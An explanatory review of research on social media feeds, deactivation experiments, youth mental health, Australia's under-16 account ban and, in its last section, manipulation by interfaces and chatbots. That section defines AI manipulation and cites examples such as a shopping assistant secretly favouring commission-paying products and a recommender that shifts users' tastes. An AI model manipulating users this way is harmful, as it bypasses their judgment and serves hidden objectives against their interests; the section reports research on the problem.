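Swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post. The journal *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed, and a language model checked the political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the signs, about one in ten, counted as hostile.

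The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three used only as a baseline for what participants saw and felt. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a trial that pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. The other 529 were in a trial that added hostile posts, about eleven a day on average, to the feeds of half the participants. Most participants noticed no change.

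People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan dislike. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy than these numbers. The 95% ranges, 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, come close to zero, and the two effects were about the same size even though one trial removed 91% of the hostile posts that people would have seen and the other added only 23%.

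In surveys placed inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts can affect how people feel about opponents, but did not test whether X's own ranking makes its users more hostile than a chronological feed would. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two feeds and found no effect on affective polarisation. Switching feeds probably changes the number of hostile posts much less than a filter built to remove them does, so the two findings may not conflict.

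They also measured attitudes only one day after the trial, and included only Democrats and Republicans who saw a fair amount of political content. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested five alternative ranking algorithms against a comparison group, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. One algorithm raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion and lowered insults, and another added news from reliable sources with varied political leanings.

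Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Wellbeing, news knowledge and support for political violence did not detectably change, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a company can make its feed less divisive without losing much of its users' time.

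Six months of re-ranked feeds did not produce a much larger change than Piccardi and colleagues saw after one week, which suggests that small effects don't simply add up week after week. The comparison is rough, though, because the two teams altered different things and used different measures. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a stronger effect if platforms adopted such rankings for everyone, but they could not test that.

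### Years, whole societies and other platforms

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, but many people have used algorithmic feeds for over a decade. All the participants lived in the United States. The studies covered Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit but not TikTok, and they provide no evidence about children. Companies also keep changing their algorithms, so even the X results describe a system that has since been replaced.

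Effects on a whole society are the hardest to measure. Suppose a ranking promotes angry posts, and politicians and journalists learn to write more of them. Those posts will also reach people with chronological feeds. Both groups in an experiment will then be angrier than they would have been without the ranking, and comparing them will not reveal this shared increase.

Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, calculates in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that Meta's experiments ruled out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD. The effect that Stray and colleagues found is just below that limit, so the two results do not conflict. The experiments changed individual participants' feeds for a matter of weeks, and Cunningham's rough guess is that the effect on the whole country over the years could be 10 or 20 times larger. That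 would allow for as much as 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a quarter to a half of the 1.1 SD rise in affective polarisation in the United States over forty years.

He doubts the true share is that large, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarisation had been growing for twenty years before social media existed. Much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries with the same platforms have not seen a similar rise.

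## Experiments in which people quit social media

In a deactivation experiment, a randomly chosen group of users stops using a platform, rather than staying on it with a changed feed. Most of these studies are about mood and mental health rather than politics. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) extends the design to AI tools.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

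*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, part of the same collaboration with Meta as the 2020 feed experiments. It recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before that year's presidential election, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Because both groups had agreed to quit for a while, participants had less reason than usual to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

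After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". On an index combining the three answers, people who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations (SD) better than the comparison group, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the people paid to stay off used the platform anyway, and the researchers scaled their estimates up to account for that.

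These effects are small. The 0.060 SD gain from quitting Facebook would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the effect is equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people moving up one step on the scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average, so quitting Facebook improved it 22% as much as a typical treatment, and quitting Instagram 15% as much. However, the comparison group's mood dipped by only 0.07 to 0.09 SD around a very tense election, and the gain from quitting Facebook was at least two thirds the size of that dip.

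The Instagram result is also less secure than the Facebook one. The researchers had listed 61 outcomes in advance, most of them political. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three false positives even if there were no real effects. They therefore calculated a q-value for each result, which is roughly the share of false positives to expect among results at least that strong. The q-value was 0.002 for Facebook but 0.139 for Instagram, well above their limit of 0.05. Taken alone, the Instagram effect would have met the 5% threshold (p = 0.016), and a reader who was only ever interested in mood could reasonably use that p-value.

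Leaving Instagram improved mood by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, while the estimates for everyone else were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. For Facebook, the gain seemed larger among people aged 35 and over. The result for young women fits a common worry about Instagram, but Allcott and colleagues had not registered these comparisons in advance and did not correct for how many they made. The differences between the four age and sex groups on Instagram were also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). These results justify a large trial on young women, but they don't yet show that Instagram affects them most.

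People who quit Facebook or Instagram mostly switched to other apps. According to tracking software, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes on all apps combined. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, with no clear drop in their total app time. The Instagram estimate therefore compares Instagram with whatever else people did on their phones, including TikTok and YouTube.

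Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, which excluded from the start anyone unwilling to quit for $25 a week. Random assignment was still worthwhile, because when Allcott and colleagues analysed the same data with standard methods for non-randomised studies, their estimates were off in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Why the reviews disagree

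Most other trials are far smaller, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses, which average their results and give more weight to the more precise ones. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and concluded that the average effect was no different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, reanalysed his data by the length of the break. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found a small benefit and called it "only weak support" for cutting back.

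Two reviews are narrower. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) covers a single outcome, and *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu and colleagues, 2025) includes only trials in which people gave up social media completely. The newest review is *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (June 2026).

| Review | What it pooled | Outcome | Average benefit in SD (95% range) |
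|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 experiments, including brief laboratory studies | A mixture, averaged within each study | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Thrul and colleagues | 20 of Ferguson's 27 | The same mixture | −0.18 for breaks under a week, 0.16 for longer ones |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 trials, 5,544 people | Wellbeing, including symptoms | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | 10 trials, 1,491 people | Depressive symptoms | 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41) |
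| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 trials of total abstinence, 4,674 people | Good and bad feelings, life satisfaction | No significant effect |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 trials, 7,160 people | Several | Depression 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32), anxiety 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34), wellbeing 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) |

Some trials appear in several of these reviews, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

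Ferguson's result doesn't show that quitting social media has no effect, though it is the one people cite for that claim. Its range of −0.02 to 0.20 includes zero, but it also includes the effects that Allcott and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues found. In After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, David Stein changed Ferguson's estimate for one laboratory study. Ferguson had counted that study as strongly favourable to social media because half an hour of it compared well with half an hour alone in a room with nothing to do. Stein's change raised the average to 0.106, and the new range (0.002 to 0.210) no longer included zero.

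Jonathan Haidt, who writes at After Babel with Zach Rausch, is a party to this dispute. His book *The Anxious Generation* argues that social media harms adolescents. Ferguson has acknowledged that some sample sizes were wrong, but Haidt and Rausch's reanalysis has also been criticized. In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response*, Matthew Jané objected that their method was inappropriate and that their results did not clearly show a benefit from breaks of several weeks.

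Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. Haidt and Rausch's theory is mainly about anxiety and depression, so they object to averages that mix in life satisfaction or passing moods. When Stein kept only the 11 of Ferguson's experiments that measured depression or anxiety, the average benefit rose to 0.26 SD. But all 11 lasted at least a week, so his filter also removed the laboratory studies and the shortest breaks, and the increase may not be due to the choice of outcome. Other results don't fit the idea that quitting mainly relieves anxiety and depression. In the June 2026 review, general wellbeing had the largest estimate, though a very imprecise one. Allcott and colleagues found the largest gain in happiness and the smallest in anxiety.

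The length of the break may also matter. Thrul and colleagues found that people who quit for less than a week felt worse, and tentatively suggested that about three weeks might be ideal. Withdrawal could explain this. If people are restless and cut off for the first few days, a one-day trial will measure little else. The June 2026 review also linked longer breaks to larger improvements in depression, but Burnell and colleagues, Lemahieu and colleagues and the review of depressive symptoms found no consistent link between the length of a break and its effects. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* mentions a trial in which people kept to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks with no effect on their wellbeing. Its own participants showed no increased desire to go back online, which fits poorly with the withdrawal explanation. All of these comparisons are between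 studies that also differ in their participants and rules.

Limiting social media use may help more than quitting it. In the review of depressive symptoms, trials that only limited use had an average benefit of 0.33 SD, about twice that of the trials of complete abstinence, whose average was not significant. But only three of the ten trials involved complete abstinence, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.36). *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) also reports that many people in the abstinence trials failed to abstain. Cutting back might help more because it lets people keep the useful part, such as messages from friends, and lose the endless scrolling. A real difference would also help to explain the null result that Lemahieu and colleagues found.

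None of this fully explains why several of the pooled effects are around 0.2 SD when the largest trial found 0.06. That trial had more than four times as many people at its final surveys as the largest review in the table, and none of the six reviews includes it. Small trials can easily produce large estimates by chance, and researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. The review of depressive symptoms found little sign of this publication bias, though Meta did leave a deactivation study of its own unpublished. Study quality is also a problem. Plackett, Blyth and Schartau (2023), in *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality. Only four of the ten depression trials kept participants who broke the rules in the analysis. Dropping those people undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, since the participants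 who managed to stay off social media may have been coping better anyway.

The large trial deserves much more trust than the averages on the effect of leaving one platform. It can't show what would happen if people cut down on all social media at once, which some of the small trials tested and which could plausibly have a larger effect. The June 2026 review estimates that a short worldwide reduction in social media use could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate extrapolates heavily from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and mostly recruited people of college age.

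### Reasons to expect error in both directions

Researchers cannot give the comparison group a placebo version of Instagram, so participants know whether they have quit. Those who expect to feel better may say that they do, which would exaggerate the harm of social media. The novelty of quitting could also improve their mood, which would have the same effect if it wears off after a month. Petrova argues that the null result for total abstinence is even more informative because expectations should have pushed the measured benefit upwards.

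Withdrawal, by contrast, would make quitting look worse than it is, as would a sample that leaves out the people most at risk. Participants in the 32 trials that Burnell and colleagues pooled were 23 years old on average, and every sample consisted of college students or adults, although much of the public worry is about children of 12 or 14. Studies that follow teenagers over several years can cover those ages, but they lack random assignment. Only one of the ten depression trials required participants to have symptoms of depression at the start, and it had the largest effect, 0.86 SD. One small trial is weak evidence, but an average over mostly healthy students could miss a benefit concentrated among people who are already unwell.

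Quitting can also do harm. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* (De Hesselle and Montag, 2024) cites a trial in which people who gave up social media became lonelier and reported lower wellbeing. This may be because social media had benefited them, or because they quit while everyone around them kept using it.

### When everyone else stays online

Sceptics often argue that social media can't have caused much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since about 2012, because quitting helps so little. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that the trials test what happens when someone quits for a few weeks after years of use, while their friends carry on, whereas the claim about teenagers concerns people who joined young and stayed for years, along with nearly everyone they knew.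 A habit of comparing oneself with others, for example, might form soon after joining and survive a three-week break.

Felton puts the difference in scale into two definitions. If Y is a person's depression score, then:

effect of quitting alone = average of [Y(only this person quits) − Y(nobody quits)]

effect of everyone quitting = average of [Y(everyone quits) − Y(nobody quits)]

In a hypothetical example, a pupil's own social media use adds 1 point to her depression score, and her schoolmates' use adds another 3, whether or not she is online herself. Her friends might show posts to her at lunch, pass on their own anxiety, or stop meeting in person. Her score falls by 1 point if she quits alone and by 4 if the whole school quits. A trial in which individual pupils quit would detect only the 1-point improvement.

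The trial would find the same 1-point improvement if her schoolmates' use *lowered* her score by 3, perhaps because it kept them cheerful. Closing the platform would then leave her 2 points worse off. So Felton's argument removes an objection to the claim that social media harmed a generation, but is not evidence for it. Felton presents the argument in much the same way, as a defence against one line of criticism.

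Taking whole groups offline would test the claim better. Princeton University and the Indonesian research firm SMRC tried a modest version of this between November 2025 and January 2026, described in SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026). They recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals, all frequent users of social media, and randomly assigned 399 to quit for a month, 701 to quit together with any willing adults in their household, and 402 to carry on as usual. Only 6.3% dropped out.

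SMRC concludes that quitting restores mental health. "Restores" is a strong word, since 93% of participants had scored in the lower half of the scale for depressive symptoms before they quit. Felton cites a working paper by the researchers as suggestive evidence that each person benefits more when others quit too. However, only about a third of the other household members stayed off social media, and most of the people whose posts someone is afraid to miss live outside the household.

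In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They tied the answers to real offers to discourage exaggeration. If everyone else stayed online, TikTok users wanted an average of $55 and Instagram users $47. When they heard that other participants at their university would also get an offer to leave, the averages fell to $39 and $37. But users were willing to pay an average of $24 for a TikTok shutdown, and $6 for an Instagram shutdown, that covered all participants at their university, themselves included. With non-users included, these averages rose to $43 and $9.

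Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Among users who wished a platform away but stayed on it, the most common reason was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. This supplies a reason to keep using a platform at a net loss, which the model by Kleinberg and colleagues lacked. If other people's use makes staying away unpleasant, a person can sensibly choose to use a platform and still be worse off than if nobody had it.

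The amount students would pay doesn't measure their mental health, and students may not resemble younger teenagers or older adults. The results also depend on how the question is asked. When asked about a four-week shutdown of the platform across campus, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. Only 5% of respondents said the same about navigation like Google Maps, which has no social side.

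## Population studies of social media and mental health

Trials of quitting social media mostly last a few weeks and include almost no children. To study longer use at younger ages, researchers either follow the same children for years or compare places where a technology arrived at different times.

### Following children for years

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, March 2026) pooled 153 studies that measured children's use of digital media and tracked their health or development over time. The studies covered 115 separate groups of children, whose average age was about 13, and typically followed them for about a year.

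The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A correlation of 0.09 with depression means that children whose social media use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.09 standard deviations above average on depression.

| Outcome | Correlation with social media use (95% range) |
|---|---|
| Problematic internet use | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Substance use | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) |
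| Internalising problems, such as anxiety and low mood | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) |
| Externalising problems, such as aggression | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| Self-injurious thoughts and behaviour | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.27) |
| Depression | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) |
| School achievement | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.02) |
| Self-perception | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) |

Social media had the worst results of the technologies because it correlated with so many different problems, though the individual correlations weren't unusually large. Video gaming, for instance, had a correlation of 0.16 with aggression but little connection with low mood, and gamers had slightly better attention. Teague and colleagues suggest that social media exposes young people to constant comparison and their peers' judgement at an age when they are especially sensitive to both, and that posts about self-harm or drugs can make them seem normal.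 The link with depression was stronger at ages 12 to 15 than at 6 to 11, which is consistent with the suggestion about age, but the review did not test these explanations.

Chris Ferguson, a psychologist whose review of experiments on quitting social media found no clear benefit, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and meta-analysis* that screen time might predict "barely 1% or less" of mental health outcomes. Squaring the correlations gives 0.8% for depression, so he is right about that outcome, but 4.4% for problematic internet use. Even a small share of the variation can matter across millions of children if social media causes it.

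It is hard to tell from these results whether social media use causes depression, because only about a fifth of them took account of how the children were doing at the start. Suppose that depression at 13 has a correlation of 0.15 with social media use at 13, simply because unhappy children go online more. Suppose also that it has a correlation of 0.6 with depression at 14, because unhappy children often stay unhappy. Use at 13 will then have a correlation of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 with depression at 14, which is the pooled figure, even if social media has no effect on anyone.

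Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, raised the same possibility in her comment for the Science Media Centre, adding that some personality traits or circumstances might lead to both heavy use and poor outcomes. She still thought the review strengthened the evidence of harm and the case for safeguards.

Some findings favour a real effect. For example, the link with depression remained when Teague and colleagues kept only the good-quality studies. Others support it less. The correlation was 0.12 in studies with up to a year of follow-up but only 0.03 in those lasting more than three years. It was also lower by 0.10, which is more than the average correlation, when clinicians or researchers assessed the depression than when children rated themselves. Perhaps children in a low mood answer every question more negatively, including those about their time online. These comparisons rest on few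 studies, though.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

A student's mood has no influence on the date when a platform reaches her college, so a staggered launch gets round much of this problem. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, admitted other colleges in batches and opened to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health. Their basic comparison was:

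effect = change in mental health at colleges that got Facebook − change over the same period at colleges still waiting

The subtraction removes lasting differences between colleges, which matter because Facebook became available at selective colleges first. It also removes anything that affected students everywhere, such as a change in the economy.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. More students also reported that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. The effect on mental health was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin think such comparisons were the main cause.

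This is the best evidence that a social media platform has harmed the mental health of a whole community. But the researchers could check only for the years before Facebook arrived that colleges that got it early followed similar trends to those that got it late. The students were also adults, and the site they used had few of the features that worry parents now and hardly anyone used it on a phone.

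The study also allows a rough check of Felton's argument that a platform's effect on a whole community may differ from its effect on one person. The 0.085 SD effect of Facebook's arrival at a college is only a little larger than the 0.060 SD effect that Allcott and colleagues found when individuals left Facebook. This comparison gives no sign that the community effect is several times the individual one. But the two studies cover periods about fifteen years apart and used different measures, and students in 2005 had spent far less of their lives on social media than participants in the later study.

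### Faster internet

Economists have used the spread of broadband in a similar way. In parts of Germany, homes were too far from the telephone exchange for copper lines to carry a fast connection, and this distance had nothing to do with residents' mental health. Golin (2022), in *The Effect of Broadband Internet on the Gender Gap in Mental Health*, found that broadband access worsened the mental health of young women but not of men. Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the Net?*, examined Italian hospital records and found that broadband increased diagnoses of mental disorders among people born between 1985 and 1995, but not among older people. In Spain, Arenas-Arroyo, Fernández-Kranz and Nollenberger linked the arrival of fibre-optic connections to more hospital cases of mental illness among teenage girls but not boys.

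These results are consistent with the fear that young people, and girls in particular, are at risk. They are weaker evidence about social media itself, because a fast connection also gives access to games, pornography and films, and leads to late nights. Hospital records include only the most serious cases, and they depend on who seeks help.

Comparisons of whole countries have been more reassuring. In *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) used surveys of nearly a million people from 2008 to 2019 and found no evidence of widespread psychological harm as Facebook use grew. But national averages can hide damage to a small group, and countries change in many other ways while people are joining Facebook. Replying to critics of this and two related papers, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) wrote that too much of the public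 discussion consists of overconfident claims from Netflix, Substack and popular books.

### Two questions about teenagers

In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch now separate two questions that people in this debate often mix up. The product safety question is whether social media is safe for children today in ordinary use. The historical trends question is whether its spread in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed. Haidt and Rausch argue that only the product safety question is urgent for parents and legislators.

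*Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), their chapter in the World Happiness Report, presents seven lines of evidence that the product is unsafe:

1. surveys of young people
2. surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians
3. corporate documents
4. studies of users at a single point in time
5. tracking studies
6. experiments in which people cut down
7. natural experiments

They treat the matter as a civil case, in which a claim only has to be more likely true than false.

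The first three lines are mainly about direct harms, such as bullying, sexual extortion and posts that promote self-harm. NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* gives some of their figures: 45% of American teenagers report that social media harms their sleep, and an estimated 10% of adolescents have problematic use. The case also includes company research on sexual harassment. Separating the two questions helps Haidt and Rausch a good deal here, because blackmailing a 14-year-old over an intimate photo is plainly harmful and would be just as bad if social media had no effect on the average user's mood.

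The case on depression and anxiety is less secure. After Babel argues that the effects are not trivial by comparing a benefit of about 0.22 standard deviations in experiments on cutting down on social media with a similar figure for the effect of childhood maltreatment on depression. But the first figure describes how people feel after a few weeks with less social media, and the second describes a lasting increase in the risk of illness, so similar figures don't make the effects equally serious. The seven lines of evidence are also not fully independent, because unhappy teenagers may go online more, which could bias both surveys at one point in time and many tracking studies.

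Haidt and Rausch also answer yes to the historical question. They reason that so many young people spend so much time on social media that its harms must have affected national rates. After Babel is more cautious, saying that the scale of the harm makes this probable but does not prove it.

### The critics' case

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made the best-known criticism in a 2024 review of Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* for *Nature*. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published by After Babel, quotes her main claim about studies that track people over time, that poor mental health leads to later social media use and not the other way round. A later review by Teague and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because so few of its results adjusted for earlier mental health, but it gives no grounds for ruling out an effect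 of social media.

Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, followed young people in Britain and found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at particular ages: 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and about 19 for both. An average over all ages would blur these differences. Lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later. Haidt and Rausch think girls suffer most, and the broadband studies support this view, but Teague and colleagues found few differences by sex.

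Odgers also thinks that Haidt dismisses other causes too quickly. He ruled out the financial crisis because unemployment fell during the 2010s, but she answered that the poorest fifth of families kept suffering from it. Felton, who defends Haidt's theory against one objection, agrees that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers and notes that suicides began to rise around 2008, about four years before other measures of their mental health worsened.

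A sense of belonging at school may matter more to young people's life satisfaction than how much they use social media. According to the summary in Commbox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), girls in the UK and Ireland who felt strongly that they belonged at school were more satisfied with life than girls who did not. This gap was four times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media, and six times as large across 47 countries. But happy pupils may find it easier to feel that they belong, and critics raise the same objection about reverse causation to the research on social media.

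Haidt and Rausch's historical claim is hardest to reconcile with differences between countries. In their *Executive summary* of the same World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago, but that young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults' in the rest of the world, where social media is just as common. If social media alone were enough to cause the decline, it should have done so in more places. It may still have contributed where something else made teenagers vulnerable, such as having little free time with friends offline. Young people may also use social media more heavily in some countries than in others, even if it is equally common.

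Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Kids Are All Right Online* that the historical argument depends too much on graphs that begin at a convenient year. Rates of distress rise and fall, often for no known reason, and a short graph can make part of a longer pattern look like the result of a new technology.

Expert bodies have not resolved the dispute. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped. A politician who consults only one report will get a confident answer that depends partly on its selection of papers.

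### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. Children and parents face no penalties.

Companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by March, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Survey results are less impressive. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers 803 children aged 10 to 15 who were surveyed just before or around the start of the law and again in March and April. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell from 85.9% to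 81.5%. Half of those who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Only 7.4% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to get round the rules.

eSafety had earlier surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. They reported a larger drop, from just under half with accounts to 31.3%, as Howell (2026) notes in *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*. Part of the difference may come from the younger children in that survey. But parents may also know less than they think. Among children who said they had recently used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the law took effect, so surveys of parents probably make compliance look better than it is.

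Two academic studies found that most teenagers kept their access to social media under Australia's ban for under-16s. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms after three months, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. Use by the younger groups might also have risen without the law, so the law may have had a modest effect even though the changes were small.

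The newest study, published on 7 December 2026, has later data but only 136 participants aged 14 and 15. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that by July, 57 of them had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group of teenagers in February 2024.

Some online activity may have moved elsewhere. In the eSafety surveys, the share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. More children used Pinterest, which eSafety did not count as restricted, and Reddit, which it did. Their use of AI chatbots did not detectably change. The surveys had no comparison group, and the first took place near the start of the summer holidays, so the season may explain part of these shifts.

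Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing all stayed about the same. Most of the children (65.4%) said the law had made no difference to them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Some missed group chats or felt isolated, while others were glad to spend less time on their phones. The share who agreed that people their age without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. This is a small sign that a law can weaken the effect Bursztyn and colleagues described, in which people stay on a platform because everyone else is there.

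Ferguson argues that the ban was unnecessary and did not work. He is right that it has so far failed to keep most children off the platforms, which also makes it a poor test of whether keeping them off would help. About 13% of the children in eSafety's surveys had an account at first and none three months later. If losing every account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, a large benefit compared with those in the quitting trials, the average for all the children would rise by only 0.026 SD. A change would have had to reach roughly 0.08 SD to be statistically significant with 803 children and eSafety's strict threshold, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between a child's scores in the two surveys. eSafety plans to survey a larger sample from the same group of families until late 2027, but those surveys may not detect a benefit either unless the platforms remove many more accounts.

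## Studies of manipulation by interfaces and chatbots

Population studies combine everything people do online. Other researchers have tested single features, such as a confusing button or a chatbot's flattering reply, to see whether they change what people choose or believe. Critics call many of these features manipulative, a word that covers several different things.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

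Suppose a gym manager wants to keep a member who is about to cancel. If he shows her how much fitter she has become, that is persuasion, because it gives her a reason and leaves her to weigh it. If he falsely tells her that she will lose a deposit, that is deception. He could also put the cancel button behind five menus and ask at each one whether she is really giving up on herself. The menus need not contain anything false, but they work by bypassing her judgment, which is roughly what people mean by manipulation. The categories overlap, since a lie is often the easiest way to manipulate someone.

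Researchers disagree about which features define manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists four: an incentive to change the person's behaviour, intent, covertness and harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition covers a shopping assistant that secretly favours products paying a commission, but it fits guilt trips badly because, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out, the person targeted often knows what is happening and gives in anyway.

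Intent is the hardest feature to apply to software. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a proposal that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. The simulated recommender that showed people unappealing articles in order to change their tastes would meet this test, but one that changed their tastes by accident would not, even though the effect on users would be the same. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial system closely enough to tell which kind it is. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers, the product or the user, or asking instead whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Foreseeability looks the most workable, because a company can test how its chatbot affects people without determining whether the chatbot intended those effects.

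### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports the best-known experiments, in which large samples of American adults were offered an invented identity-theft protection service that they believed they would have to pay for. Each person saw one of three designs, chosen at random. The neutral version had plain buttons for accepting and declining. The mild version marked acceptance as "recommended" and made people who declined confirm that they did not want to protect their data. The aggressive version also held them on several pages about identity theft and finished with a confusingly worded question.

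The same offer was accepted by 11.3% of people with the neutral design, 25.8% with the mild design, and 41.9% with the aggressive design. About 31 in every 100 people therefore accepted only because of the aggressive design. The price made little difference. The aggressive design angered people but the mild one did not, which suggests that a company can double its sign-ups with a mild design without losing goodwill. Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design.

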